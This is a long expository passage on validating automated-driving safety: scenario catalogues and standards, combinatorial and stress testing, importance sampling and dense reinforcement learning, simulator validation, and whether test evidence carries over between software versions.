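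*Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) gives the example of a cut-in. In the functional scenario, a car in the left lane overtakes the automated car and moves into the right lane between it and a third vehicle ahead. The logical scenario below uses some of Hungar's ranges, and the last column shows one of the countless concrete scenarios they allow.

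| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the other car crosses the lane marking | 2 to 20 s | 5 s |
| Its speed at that moment, relative to the automated car | 5 m/s slower to 2 m/s faster | 4 m/s slower |
| Its distance ahead of the automated car | 3 to 12 m | 10 m |
| Distance from the automated car to the third vehicle | 25 to 110 m | 40 m |
| Time from crossing the marking to being halfway over it | 0.5 to 4 s | 2 s |

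In another of Hungar's examples, the vehicle ahead changes lanes, and the automated car may either slow down or change lanes too. Hungar writes a separate logical scenario for each response because different events follow. Engineers can turn verbal descriptions into numbers like this because roads have lanes, gaps and speeds to measure, but there is no comparable scenario language for the tasks people give a general-purpose AI model.

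### Where scenarios come from

Engineers draw test scenarios from several sources because each has gaps. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo combined them. Police crash records cover the whole country, but they contain little about how the vehicles moved before impact and omit many minor crashes. Waymo therefore added dashcam footage, recordings from its own cars, and studies that put cameras and sensors in ordinary drivers' cars. Its experts also systematically combined types of road user, manoeuvres and road features, which can produce situations that nobody has recorded. They then removed scenarios the car could not meet in its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a car that never makes unprotected left turns doesn't need tests of them.

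Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, conclude that nobody can guarantee a complete catalogue of scenarios. Experts overlook things, and recordings contain only what happened where and when somebody chose to record. Even a complete catalogue may be out of date by the time the car goes on sale, because new kinds of vehicle and new traffic rules appear. Engineers can save effort by leaving out whole classes of scenario, but they need a sound argument that those classes don't matter.

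ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (November 2022), is the international standard for this work. It sets out a process that runs from defining the scenarios to executing the tests and evaluating safety. Its annexes group critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in traffic, perception or control of the vehicle. For instance, a cut-in is a traffic problem, and low sun in a camera is a perception problem. The annexes also cover scenario databases and ways of choosing parameter values. According to Kusano and colleagues, the standard allows the safety target to be either a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or a model driver whose performance the system must match.

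ISO (2022) limits the framework to motorways and similar controlled-access roads, so it does not cover the city streets where most robotaxis operate. It also excludes misuse and cybersecurity. A companion standard, ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), explains how to turn scenarios into test cases and includes coverage criteria. These criteria measure the tests against written requirements and the stated operating conditions, so a hazard missing from both would not lower the score.

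### Ten billion runs or 121

One of Steininger's examples has a car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a bend in the rain. The logical scenario has ten parameters:

- the lane width, the radius of the bend and the position of a speed-limit sign
- the position and speed of the jam
- the car's own speed and its distance from the jam
- the temperature, the rainfall and the size of the raindrops

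If a scenario has ten parameters and engineers try ten values of each, they get ten billion concrete scenarios. At ten seconds of computing time per run, one computer would need about 3,200 years to run them all.

Combinatorial testing avoids most of these runs by assuming that a failure depends on only a few parameters at once. Its simplest form, pairwise testing, requires every value of each parameter to occur at least once with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover. Each run sets all ten parameters and therefore covers 45 combinations. At least 100 runs are necessary, and 121 are enough.

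To construct the 121 runs, engineers temporarily give each parameter an eleventh value and number the values from 0 to 10. They label each run with two numbers, a and b, which also go from 0 to 10. If the parameters are numbered j = 0 to 9, then in run (a, b) parameter j takes the value

(a + j × b) mod 11

where "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, any two values of any two parameters occur together in exactly one of the 11 × 11 runs. The engineers can then replace the extra value with any of the real ones.

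Pairwise testing misses most failures that need three conditions at once. The Cruise crash in San Francisco involved at least three. Suppose the car fails only in the heaviest rain, on the tightest bend, when traffic is at a standstill. Each pair of these conditions occurs somewhere in the 121 runs, but all three may never occur together. There are 120,000 possible combinations of three values, and the runs cover at most 14,520 of them, or 12%. A similar construction covers every combination of three in 1,331 runs and every combination of four in 14,641.

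A failure can also lie between the chosen values. Engineers who test gaps of 8 m and 9 m usually assume that the car will behave similarly at 8.5 m. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this is unsafe for machine-learned perception, which may misclassify an object after a tiny change in the image. If nobody made ice on the truck ahead a parameter, none of the ten billion runs would include it. Menzel and colleagues therefore think that combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but lack a meaningful measure of coverage.

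### From test results to risk

To get from test results to a failure rate, engineers need to know how often the car will meet each kind of scenario. The rate per mile is

Σ λᵢ pᵢ + λ₀ p₀

Here λᵢ is how many times per mile the car meets scenario class i, and pᵢ is the probability that it fails in such an encounter. The last term covers everything outside the catalogue in the same way. Hungar also multiplies each product by the severity of the accident. In his cut-in example, the risk is highest when the other car is about 4 m/s slower and leaves a gap of about 9 m. Smaller gaps are more dangerous but occur less often. Tests can measure pᵢ, but in 2018 Hungar found little valid data on how often scenarios occur and only rough models of severity.

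Even for a scenario in the catalogue, a modest number of successful tests is weak evidence of a low crash rate. Suppose cut-ins happen once per 100 miles, and a company wants to show that they cause less than one crash per 100 million miles. The car must crash in fewer than one in a million cut-ins. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 million cut-ins without a crash, with the same mix of gaps and speeds as on real roads. Importance sampling allows a more dangerous mix by reweighting the results. After 500 cut-ins without a crash, the company could claim only that cut-ins cause less than one crash per 17,000 miles.

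An example with invented figures shows what happens to the last term. Engineers have tested both classes in their catalogue, so coverage is 100%. They fix every failure they found and rerun the tests.

| Scenario class | How often the car meets it | Probability of a crash | Crashes per billion miles before fixes | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Once per 100 miles | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 |
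| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | Once per 1,000 miles | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Anything outside the catalogue | Once per million miles | 1 in 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | | 130 | 100 |

Coverage is the number of listed scenario classes that engineers have tested, divided by the number listed. Unlisted classes, which include the unknown unsafe scenarios of ISO 21448's Area 3, appear in neither number, so coverage can be 100% whether the risk from them is tiny or enormous. Fixing failures found in testing might also reduce that risk, but tests drawn from the list can't reveal whether it does.

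Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use a similar sum for the probability that a car fails in a randomly chosen scenario. Their sum has no last term because they assume the logical scenarios divide up the whole ODD, so, like Putze and colleagues' sum, it is correct only if the catalogue is complete.

### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

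Before Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios. In each, another road user did something surprising and the car had to brake or swerve. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the method in 2022.

Researchers compared the car with a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the danger when it arises. No human is always this attentive. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the simulated driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to another driver's action. The researchers also gave it an advantage by simulating braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counting only the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose one.

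The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the car had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each group. It also had to meet this standard across all vehicle conflicts combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. The model reacted faster in the pedestrian and cyclist conflicts, which made up 48% of the scenarios. Waymo ran every test in simulation, mostly with sensor data it had recorded on a test track. It repeated about 70 of the tests on the track with dummies to check that the simulator did not understate collisions.

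Waymo started with the scenario catalogue from its earlier service in the Phoenix suburbs. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as common in San Francisco. Engineers therefore added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd or jumping out of the back of a delivery truck.

The car passed, which is good evidence that it could handle the sudden mistakes of others at least as well as an unusually attentive driver. The result can't be used as a crash rate, because Waymo didn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The tests also excluded sensor failures, conflicts that the car itself starts, and any further collision after it has stopped or swerved into another lane. Waymo used other methods for some of these.

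Waymo also compared the catalogue with events from the road. When a test driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done alone. They reviewed 419 such simulations in which the car would have collided after another road user did something surprising. The catalogue didn't cover 106 of them (25%), so Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle was leaving a parking space or driveway, which is common in cities, but in a way the engineers had not included.

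The 25% is the share of sampled simulated collisions that the catalogue missed, not the share of all driving. It is still the right kind of check, because the events came from the road and could expose gaps in the catalogue. Kusano and colleagues believe that repeating the process converges on a representative set of scenarios. A series of reviews with a falling share of uncovered events would support that, but they report only one.

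### When to stop

Betschinske and colleagues report wide agreement that scenario-based testing is more efficient than road mileage, but they also cite a finding that identifying all the relevant classes of scenario needs more research. Zhao and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop and no estimate of the risk that remains. Engineers should stop testing when the remaining risk is acceptable, but coverage does not measure that risk.

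Zhao and colleagues also question whether choosing difficult scenarios always makes a car safer. They cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults could do less good than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

They compare the two approaches for a car with one fault, which makes it fail in a share q of all the scenarios it meets. If engineers test t scenarios at random, as ordinary driving does, and fix the fault if they find it, the expected failure probability afterwards is

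q (1 − q)^t

If they run tᵢ tests in each class i instead, and each test has a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault, it is

q × Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where Π means multiplying together the results for all the classes.

Suppose there are 100 classes of scenarios and 10,000 tests, and a fault causes failures in 1% of the scenarios in only one class. Scenario-based testing with 100 tests per class has a 63% chance of finding the fault. Random testing has only a 10% chance if that class makes up 0.1% of the scenarios on the road, but is almost certain to find the fault if the class makes up 10%. The fault also causes 100 times as many failures on the road in the second case. Compared with random testing, scenario-based testing on average prevents about 5 failures per million scenarios in the first case and allows 366 more in the second. The two methods perform equally well when the class makes up 1% of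 the scenarios on the road.

The comparison assumes that both approaches get the same number of tests, which favours random testing if it has to happen on the road. A company can simulate thousands of cut-ins in the time a test car takes to encounter one on the road. It can also use both approaches, since ordinary driving should quickly expose common faults and the company can then use chosen scenarios to look for rarer ones. PEGASUS engineers combined the two by searching the logical scenarios in simulation, repeating selected ones on a test track, and using road drives to find unexpected situations to add to the database. Even so, Steininger concluded that valid statistical proof of the system's safety was impossible before it went on sale.

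*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for tests in simulators that use machine learning to generate traffic. Engineers may stop when, over a recent series of runs, coverage has barely grown, few new kinds of failure have appeared and the estimated failure probability has a narrow margin of error. The catalogue must also have no unresolved gaps in the categories the engineers require. The rule is sensible for deciding when more runs of the same simulator are no longer worthwhile. But if the simulator never generates an articulated bus, the tests can meet every condition without testing how the car follows one.

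### One limit for all scenarios

Sorting results by scenario is useful even without a complete catalogue, because an overall average can hide large differences between scenarios. NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj showed this for camera noise in *When and How Severely* (June 2026). They tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path from camera images and explains its decision in words, by adding random noise to 1,996 recorded clips at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70. They set the safe limit at the strongest noise for which the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of its noise-free level.

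The noise limit was 50 for all the clips together. Among the six scenario categories with at least 30 clips, the limit was also 50 for lane keeping and following another vehicle. The other four (passing, turning right, stop signals and intersections) stayed within the error budget at 70, the strongest noise tested. A single limit of 50 would therefore keep the system from operating in conditions it could handle in those four categories. The evidence is strong only for right turns and passing. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit stayed at 70 in 97.5% of the samples for right turns and 87% for passing, but in only 56% for stop signals and 58% for intersections.

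A limit that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict. The limit was only 30 when the car had to edge to the right, as it might to get around an obstacle, but this category had just seven clips. A high tolerance for noise also didn't mean that failures were mild. In cases where noise changed the model's explanation, its path usually changed much more too. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases had very large changes of path, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. An engineer who looked only at the noise limits would rank stop signals as safer than lane keeping.

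These results come from one model and one dataset, and a large change of path is not necessarily a crash. The researchers also classed 438 of the 1,996 recorded clips (22%) as "other", so even a reliable limit for every named scenario category would not cover those clips.

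## Finding and weighing rare failures in simulation

A computer can search a simulator for dangerous situations, so engineers don't have to list every one they test. It can also estimate how often those situations would cause a crash in real traffic. These two tasks are easy to confuse because both produce simulated crashes. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating the probability of failure. An engineer who wants to repair the car may need only one crash to study, but deciding whether the car is safe enough requires the probability of failure. Even a thousand simulated crashes don't provide that probability if the search found them by making traffic far more dangerous than it really is.

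### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. The car's software drives in simulation while a second program controls whatever is normally left to chance, such as pedestrians' movements and the size of sensor errors. The second program often uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well.

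In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and explained why the score has to reflect likelihood. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash will find one that no driver could have avoided.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step the search program chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. It was scored as follows:

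- at each step before a crash, −log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual the chosen movements and errors are
- if the run ends without a crash, −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between the car and the pedestrian
- for a crash, 0

The large penalty makes finding a crash the first priority, and the distance term guides early attempts closer to one. The penalty at each step then steers the search towards the crash that needs the least unusual behaviour.

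The program found crashes in all three versions of the scene. In two of them the pedestrian was to blame, so the engineers learned nothing about how to improve the car. The third exposed a real fault with an obvious remedy. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, which left it too little time to brake. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search has a general tendency to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same types. Building knowledge about driving into the score led the search to find a wider variety of crashes.

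Even a perfect search would not give a failure rate. Suppose one kind of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a billion, and another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 10 billion. The second kind is 100 times as common, but the search would return the first because it looks for the single most likely way to crash.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version that runs a new system and an old one in parallel and looks for the most likely events in which only the new one fails. They used it to compare the prototype with the collision-avoidance system it was meant to replace. This is an efficient way to look for new weaknesses, but finding none may only mean the search was too short.

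### Estimating how often crashes happen

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability μ is to simulate ordinary traffic n times and count the failures. The relative error, meaning the standard error divided by μ, is

√((1 − μ) / (nμ)) ≈ 1 / √(nμ)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that requires 100 million runs. For a relative error of 1% at the same failure rate, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a figure of 10 billion runs.

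Importance sampling reduces this number by making traffic more dangerous and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in real traffic, and let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

μ = Σ P(x) f(x)

Now choose a more dangerous distribution q(x), called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

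The tester can therefore draw runs from q, multiply each failure by the weight P(x)/q(x), and take the average over all runs. Suppose the gap is below 5 m in one of every 1,000 real cut-ins but in half of simulated ones. The weight is 0.001/0.5, so each simulated crash at such a gap counts as 0.002 of a crash. With enough runs, the average approaches the true failure rate under P, as long as q can produce every failure that P can.

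Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the perfect proposal would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, μ, so one run would be enough to find it. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing μ.

A good proposal can still save an enormous amount of work. Suppose one run in ten fails under q, and every failure has the same weight. With μ at one in a million, that weight is 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative error becomes

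√((1 − 0.1) / (0.1n)) = √(9/n)

which is 10% after 900 runs. These would include about 90 failures, and 90 × 0.00001/900 gives one in a million, as it should. The tester has replaced 100 million runs with 900. The same mathematics applies to other random processes, including the outputs of AI agents, for which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion.

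### A kind of failure that the samples miss

Suppose the 90 failures all came from hard cut-ins, but the car also fails when a motorcyclist passes between lanes. In real traffic, each kind of failure occurs in one run in a million, so the true failure probability is two in a million. The proposal was designed to produce cut-ins at the expense of other events, so it produces the motorcyclist failure only once in a billion runs.

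The 900 runs will almost certainly contain no motorcyclist failures. The estimate will be one in a million, half the true value, and the reported error will still be 10%. More runs shrink the reported error without correcting the estimate. After 9 million runs, the reported error would be 0.1%, and the chance of having missed every motorcyclist failure would still be 99%.

The method is still correct on average, but this is of no practical use. If the motorcyclist failure did turn up in the 900 runs, its weight would be 1,000, and the estimated probability would jump to about 1.1, which is impossible. This would happen in about one experiment in a million, just often enough to balance all the experiments that estimate half the true probability.

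Arief and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple case, where one quantity has a bell-shaped distribution and the system fails at either extreme. If the tester shifts the curve to centre on one extreme, the estimate converges to the probability of that extreme alone, and the measured error stays small. The missed extreme can even be the more likely one. If the sampled extreme lies 4.75 standard deviations from the middle and the missed one lies 3.8 in the other direction, the estimate is about 70 times too low.

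One proposed remedy has two stages. A neural network first learns a boundary meant to enclose all the failures. The tester then finds the most likely failure in each part of the enclosed region and samples around all of them. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability. A poor network makes the bound too high, but not too low. This guarantee holds only if making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. That assumption is reasonable for braking, where a shorter gap is usually worse, but much less so for machine-learned perception, which might miss a pedestrian at 30 m and detect the same person at 20 m and 40 m.

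A simpler precaution, called defensive sampling, draws some of the runs from the ordinary traffic distribution, P. If a tenth of them come from P, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents impossible estimates like 1.1. But the motorcyclist failure would still occur only once in about 10 million runs. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, which loses most of the reduction in runs.

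Long drives are also a problem because the tester changes the odds at every step, and the weight for the whole run is the product of the ratios from each step. If the proposal makes each of 100 steps 10% more likely than in real traffic, the weight is about 1/13,800. Small differences at each step multiply into huge differences in weight between runs, and a few runs dominate the average. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) conclude in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions in complex surroundings.

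Importance splitting, which Liu and Feng describe as the other main approach, avoids these weights. The simulator copies the runs that pass some threshold of danger, such as a very small gap, and drops the rest. If there are six thresholds, the last being a crash, and one in ten of the remaining runs passes each one, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Passing each threshold is common enough to measure with a modest number of runs. But if the motorcyclist failure begins with traffic that looks safe, the simulator may drop those runs at the first threshold.

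### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to make importance sampling work for whole drives. The researchers trained the surrounding traffic and left the car under test unchanged. Nearly all the simulated vehicles behaved like human drivers. At selected moments, the vehicle posing the greatest danger could make a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability set by a neural network. Because the network changed the odds at only a few moments, the importance weights stayed manageable.

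The curse of rarity makes such a network hard to train, since almost every moment of driving is uninformative. The researchers therefore removed the moments when no move by another vehicle could noticeably affect the risk of a crash, and joined the rest together. In a trial where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while an ordinary version trained on all the data made no progress.

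The researchers also ran into the problem of missed failures during training. The score penalised crashes with large weights, which make the estimate unstable, and was zero for runs without a crash. A network trained only on its own choices could therefore improve its score by avoiding the crashes that were hardest to measure. When the researchers trained a network this way, its tests underestimated the crash rate. They then collected the training data with a fixed rule that gave the hostile move a 1% probability at each step, regardless of the network's output.

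The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
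| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The tests on the two Michigan tracks used a real Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system (ADS). The other vehicles were virtual, and the car received their positions by radio. The tests therefore covered the car's decisions and physical handling, but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

The figures for ordinary traffic on the tracks are presumably calculations, since nobody drove 25 million laps for comparison. The researchers also simplified the traffic model for the tracks to keep the number of laps low. With the full model, they expected to need about 10,000 laps instead of 10 million. The speed-up of 100,000 or more therefore applies to simplified traffic, and about 1,000 is a fairer figure for the method.

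For the two-lane highway they did run the comparison, simulating 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, where about one in 6.3 million ended in a crash, and 3.15 million in the trained traffic, where one in 312 did. After weighting, the crash rates, mix of crash types and impact speeds agreed. This is strong evidence that the method had not missed half the failures. But 234 million drives at that rate contain only about 37 crashes, so the method could have missed a kind of failure that caused one crash in ten, and the comparison could easily have failed to show it. Both runs also used the same simulator, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether the simulated traffic behaved like real traffic.

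### From simulated traffic to learned worlds

Some of the same researchers have since turned the method into a test that an independent body could run. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they combine it with a check of basic skills, such as following another car, that is closer to a driving test. They include these skills because failures also occur in routine driving, citing a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

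*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to a newer version of Autoware. That version had 6 of the 14 basic skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also exposed several unsafe scenarios that nobody had identified. These results apply to Autoware, not to commercial robotaxis. Autoware's crash rate is also easy to estimate, unlike that of a car that crashes less often than people do, because 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce almost a hundred crashes.

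Other work tries to make the simulated crashes more believable. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that began in similar circumstances and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. It divides a crash into four stages, in which the driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, reacts to the emergency and collides. A driver simulated this way may notice the danger and brake too late, as people do, whereas the pedestrians in the early stress tests could walk into the car.

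A larger change has come from learned world models, which are neural networks that generate the surroundings instead of assembling them from hand-built roads and vehicles. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. According to a talk listed by NeurIPS, *Genie 3*, that model responds in real time and keeps a scene consistent for minutes. Waymo trained its version further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. (Lidar measures distances with laser light.)

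Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change what the Waymo car does, to see how a recorded drive would have gone if the car had not given way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a scene in words, such as Waymo's examples of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. The learned model fills in parts of a scene that the cameras did not record. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings lack those parts, so they break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

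There is little public evidence that the simulation is realistic. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements. Scenes that start from real footage, including ordinary dashcam video, are probably the best supported, and Waymo says they are the most realistic. The elephant scene is among the least supported, because Waymo presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants to compare it with. A scene can look right to a person while its simulated laser echoes are wrong, and the car may then pass or fail because of that error.

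### Checking a simulator against the road

Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but not the error in the simulator. If sudden cut-ins are three times as common on the road as in the simulated traffic, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be a third of the true rate, however many drives the tester runs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists validated simulation models among the typical requirements for accelerated testing.

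Engineers can check the parts of a simulator separately. They check the vehicle's movement by repeating the same manoeuvre on a track and comparing the braking distances and paths. They check the sensors by rebuilding a recorded scene in the simulator and seeing whether the perception software detects the same objects in both. They check the traffic by comparing speeds, gaps and lane changes with recordings of human drivers. This last check can reveal basic problems, such as simulated drivers that never crash. That is the default in SUMO, the traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues used, because its designers wanted smooth traffic. The researchers had to replace the default drivers with models fitted to large recordings of real driving in Michigan.

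Engineers then need to test the whole system, since small errors in each part can combine. Waymo did some of this when it repeated about 70 of its collision-avoidance tests on a track. Even if Waymo had picked those tests at random and all 70 track results had matched the simulator's, it could be 95% confident only that the simulator was wrong in fewer than about 4% of such tests. That is good enough for comparing the car with an attentive driver, but it is a weak basis for estimating the rate of failures that occur once in a million runs, because those failures could all be among the 4% that the simulator gets wrong.

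Human drivers have enough crashes each year to test a simulator's crash rates in detail. A new ADS has no comparable crash record, so its developers can check that the simulator predicts common events, such as hard braking, but have to assume that it is also accurate for rare ones.

Drives in which a person or a safety monitor intervened are little help in validating a simulator, because engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive, and using it to validate the same simulator would be circular.

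A company with a large driverless fleet can test its simulator better by using it to predict the fleet's crash rate, then comparing the prediction with the crashes that follow. At the rates Waymo reports, its cars have been in about 180 injury crashes. That is enough to check a predicted injury rate to within about 15%, and to check the more common types of crash separately. The prediction has to come before the crashes, because engineers can adjust a simulator to match a record they already have. A correct prediction would be the most persuasive evidence for a simulator, but a company can't have it before its first release.

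### What a simulator cannot produce

Importance sampling can fail because the proposal distribution misses an event that the simulated traffic contains. If the simulated traffic doesn't contain the event at all, its probability P(x) is zero in the simulator, whatever its probability on the road, and no proposal, search or number of runs can produce it.

In Feng and colleagues' simulator, every vehicle could choose one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking, or change lanes to the left or right. Each lane change took one second. The researchers say they mainly covered road layout and moving objects, two of the six layers in a scheme for describing driving. They largely left road signs and rules, weather, digital communications, and temporary changes such as roadworks for later work.

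Such a simulator can still produce surprises. In one run, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, which opened a space for a second vehicle to change lanes 2.8 seconds later and cause a crash. Nobody had written that sequence down, so we can reasonably call it an unknown unsafe scenario, although it was a new combination of moves that the researchers had supplied.

The way a simulation search is set up limits which failures it can find, and several real robotaxi failures fall outside such limits. Adaptive stress testing, as Koren and colleagues set it up, ends a run at the first collision, so it could not have found the Cruise failure in San Francisco, which came after the impact. A search that scores only collisions would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody. A simulator that doesn't model the phone network would not reproduce the incident in which robotaxis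 stopped when a concert overloaded the network.

A learned world model relaxes these limits because it can generate a scene with an elephant in the road without anyone having built an elephant for the simulator. But somebody still has to request that scene or wait for the model to generate it unprompted. The model's limits are also harder to see. Engineers can read a conventional simulator's list of moves and notice that it has no roadworks, but they can't inspect a neural network to find the scenes it will never generate or will always get wrong.

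A learned world model also does not provide the true probabilities that importance sampling needs. If it generates scenes freely, their frequencies reflect its training videos, and people are much more likely to film a tornado than an empty street. The model is therefore better suited to finding failures than to estimating their rate, unless the company separately measures how often each situation occurs on the road.

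Developers can estimate how much a simulator leaves out by checking whether it could have produced each surprising event their cars meet on the road. Waymo checked its scenario catalogue in a similar way. If the simulator could have produced all 100 events in a sample, developers could conclude with 95% confidence that it leaves out fewer than 3% of the surprises their cars currently meet, though they would still not know how dangerous the missing ones are.

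## Whether evidence about one software version counts for the next

Road miles, scenario tests and simulations are evidence about the version of the software that produced them. Strictly speaking, when a company updates the software, its count of failure-free miles goes back to zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, explain that under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under this rule, a company that updated its software every week could never count more than a week's driving, which even for Waymo is far short of the 275 million miles that the classical bound requires.

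Discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful. Salako and colleagues point out that a small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the old evidence loses only some of its relevance. It is difficult to work out how much. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors often either reuse the old evidence in full or ignore it.

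### Is the new version at least as safe?

If the old version drove a long way without a failure and the new version is at least as safe, then the new version's failure rate must be at least as low as the rate estimated from the old version's miles. The weak point in this argument for carrying evidence over is the claim that the new version is at least as safe.

The claim that a new version is at least as safe as the old one is easiest to defend when engineers add a safeguard and change nothing else. If a new monitor can only stop the car in situations where the old version would have crashed, the new version fails in a subset of the situations in which the old one failed. Its failure rate can't be higher, however often each situation occurs. Real monitors may not meet this condition, since one that brakes for a shadow may cause a crash the old version would have avoided.

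Fixing a bug provides weaker support, because the fix can add a new fault or, like Waymo's school-bus fix, fail to stop the original problem from recurring. A better component can also make the whole system worse when it meets a specification that misdescribes what the system needs (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*). Retraining a neural network is probably the hardest case. It can change the car's behaviour in many situations at once, so nobody can assume that the new failures are a subset of the old ones.

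Assessors therefore need to quantify their confidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar past changes reduced reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another success after n successes in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so an assessor with no other information would need 98 successful updates in a row to be 99% confident about the next. But an assessor can count an update as a success only after establishing that it did not raise the failure rate. For deaths, that could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving per update.

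Regulators in other industries rely on similar claims. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one, and the US medical device regulator has a simplified route for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified the confidence in such a claim.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

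In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results arrive. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this by requiring only the beliefs an assessor can defend. It considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

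Zhao and colleagues give an example in which p, the human rate, is the 2013 figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε, the developers' target, is a hundred times lower. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the target, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple safety system that can stop the car when the main software fails. The assessor has no view on how the other 10% of probability is distributed.

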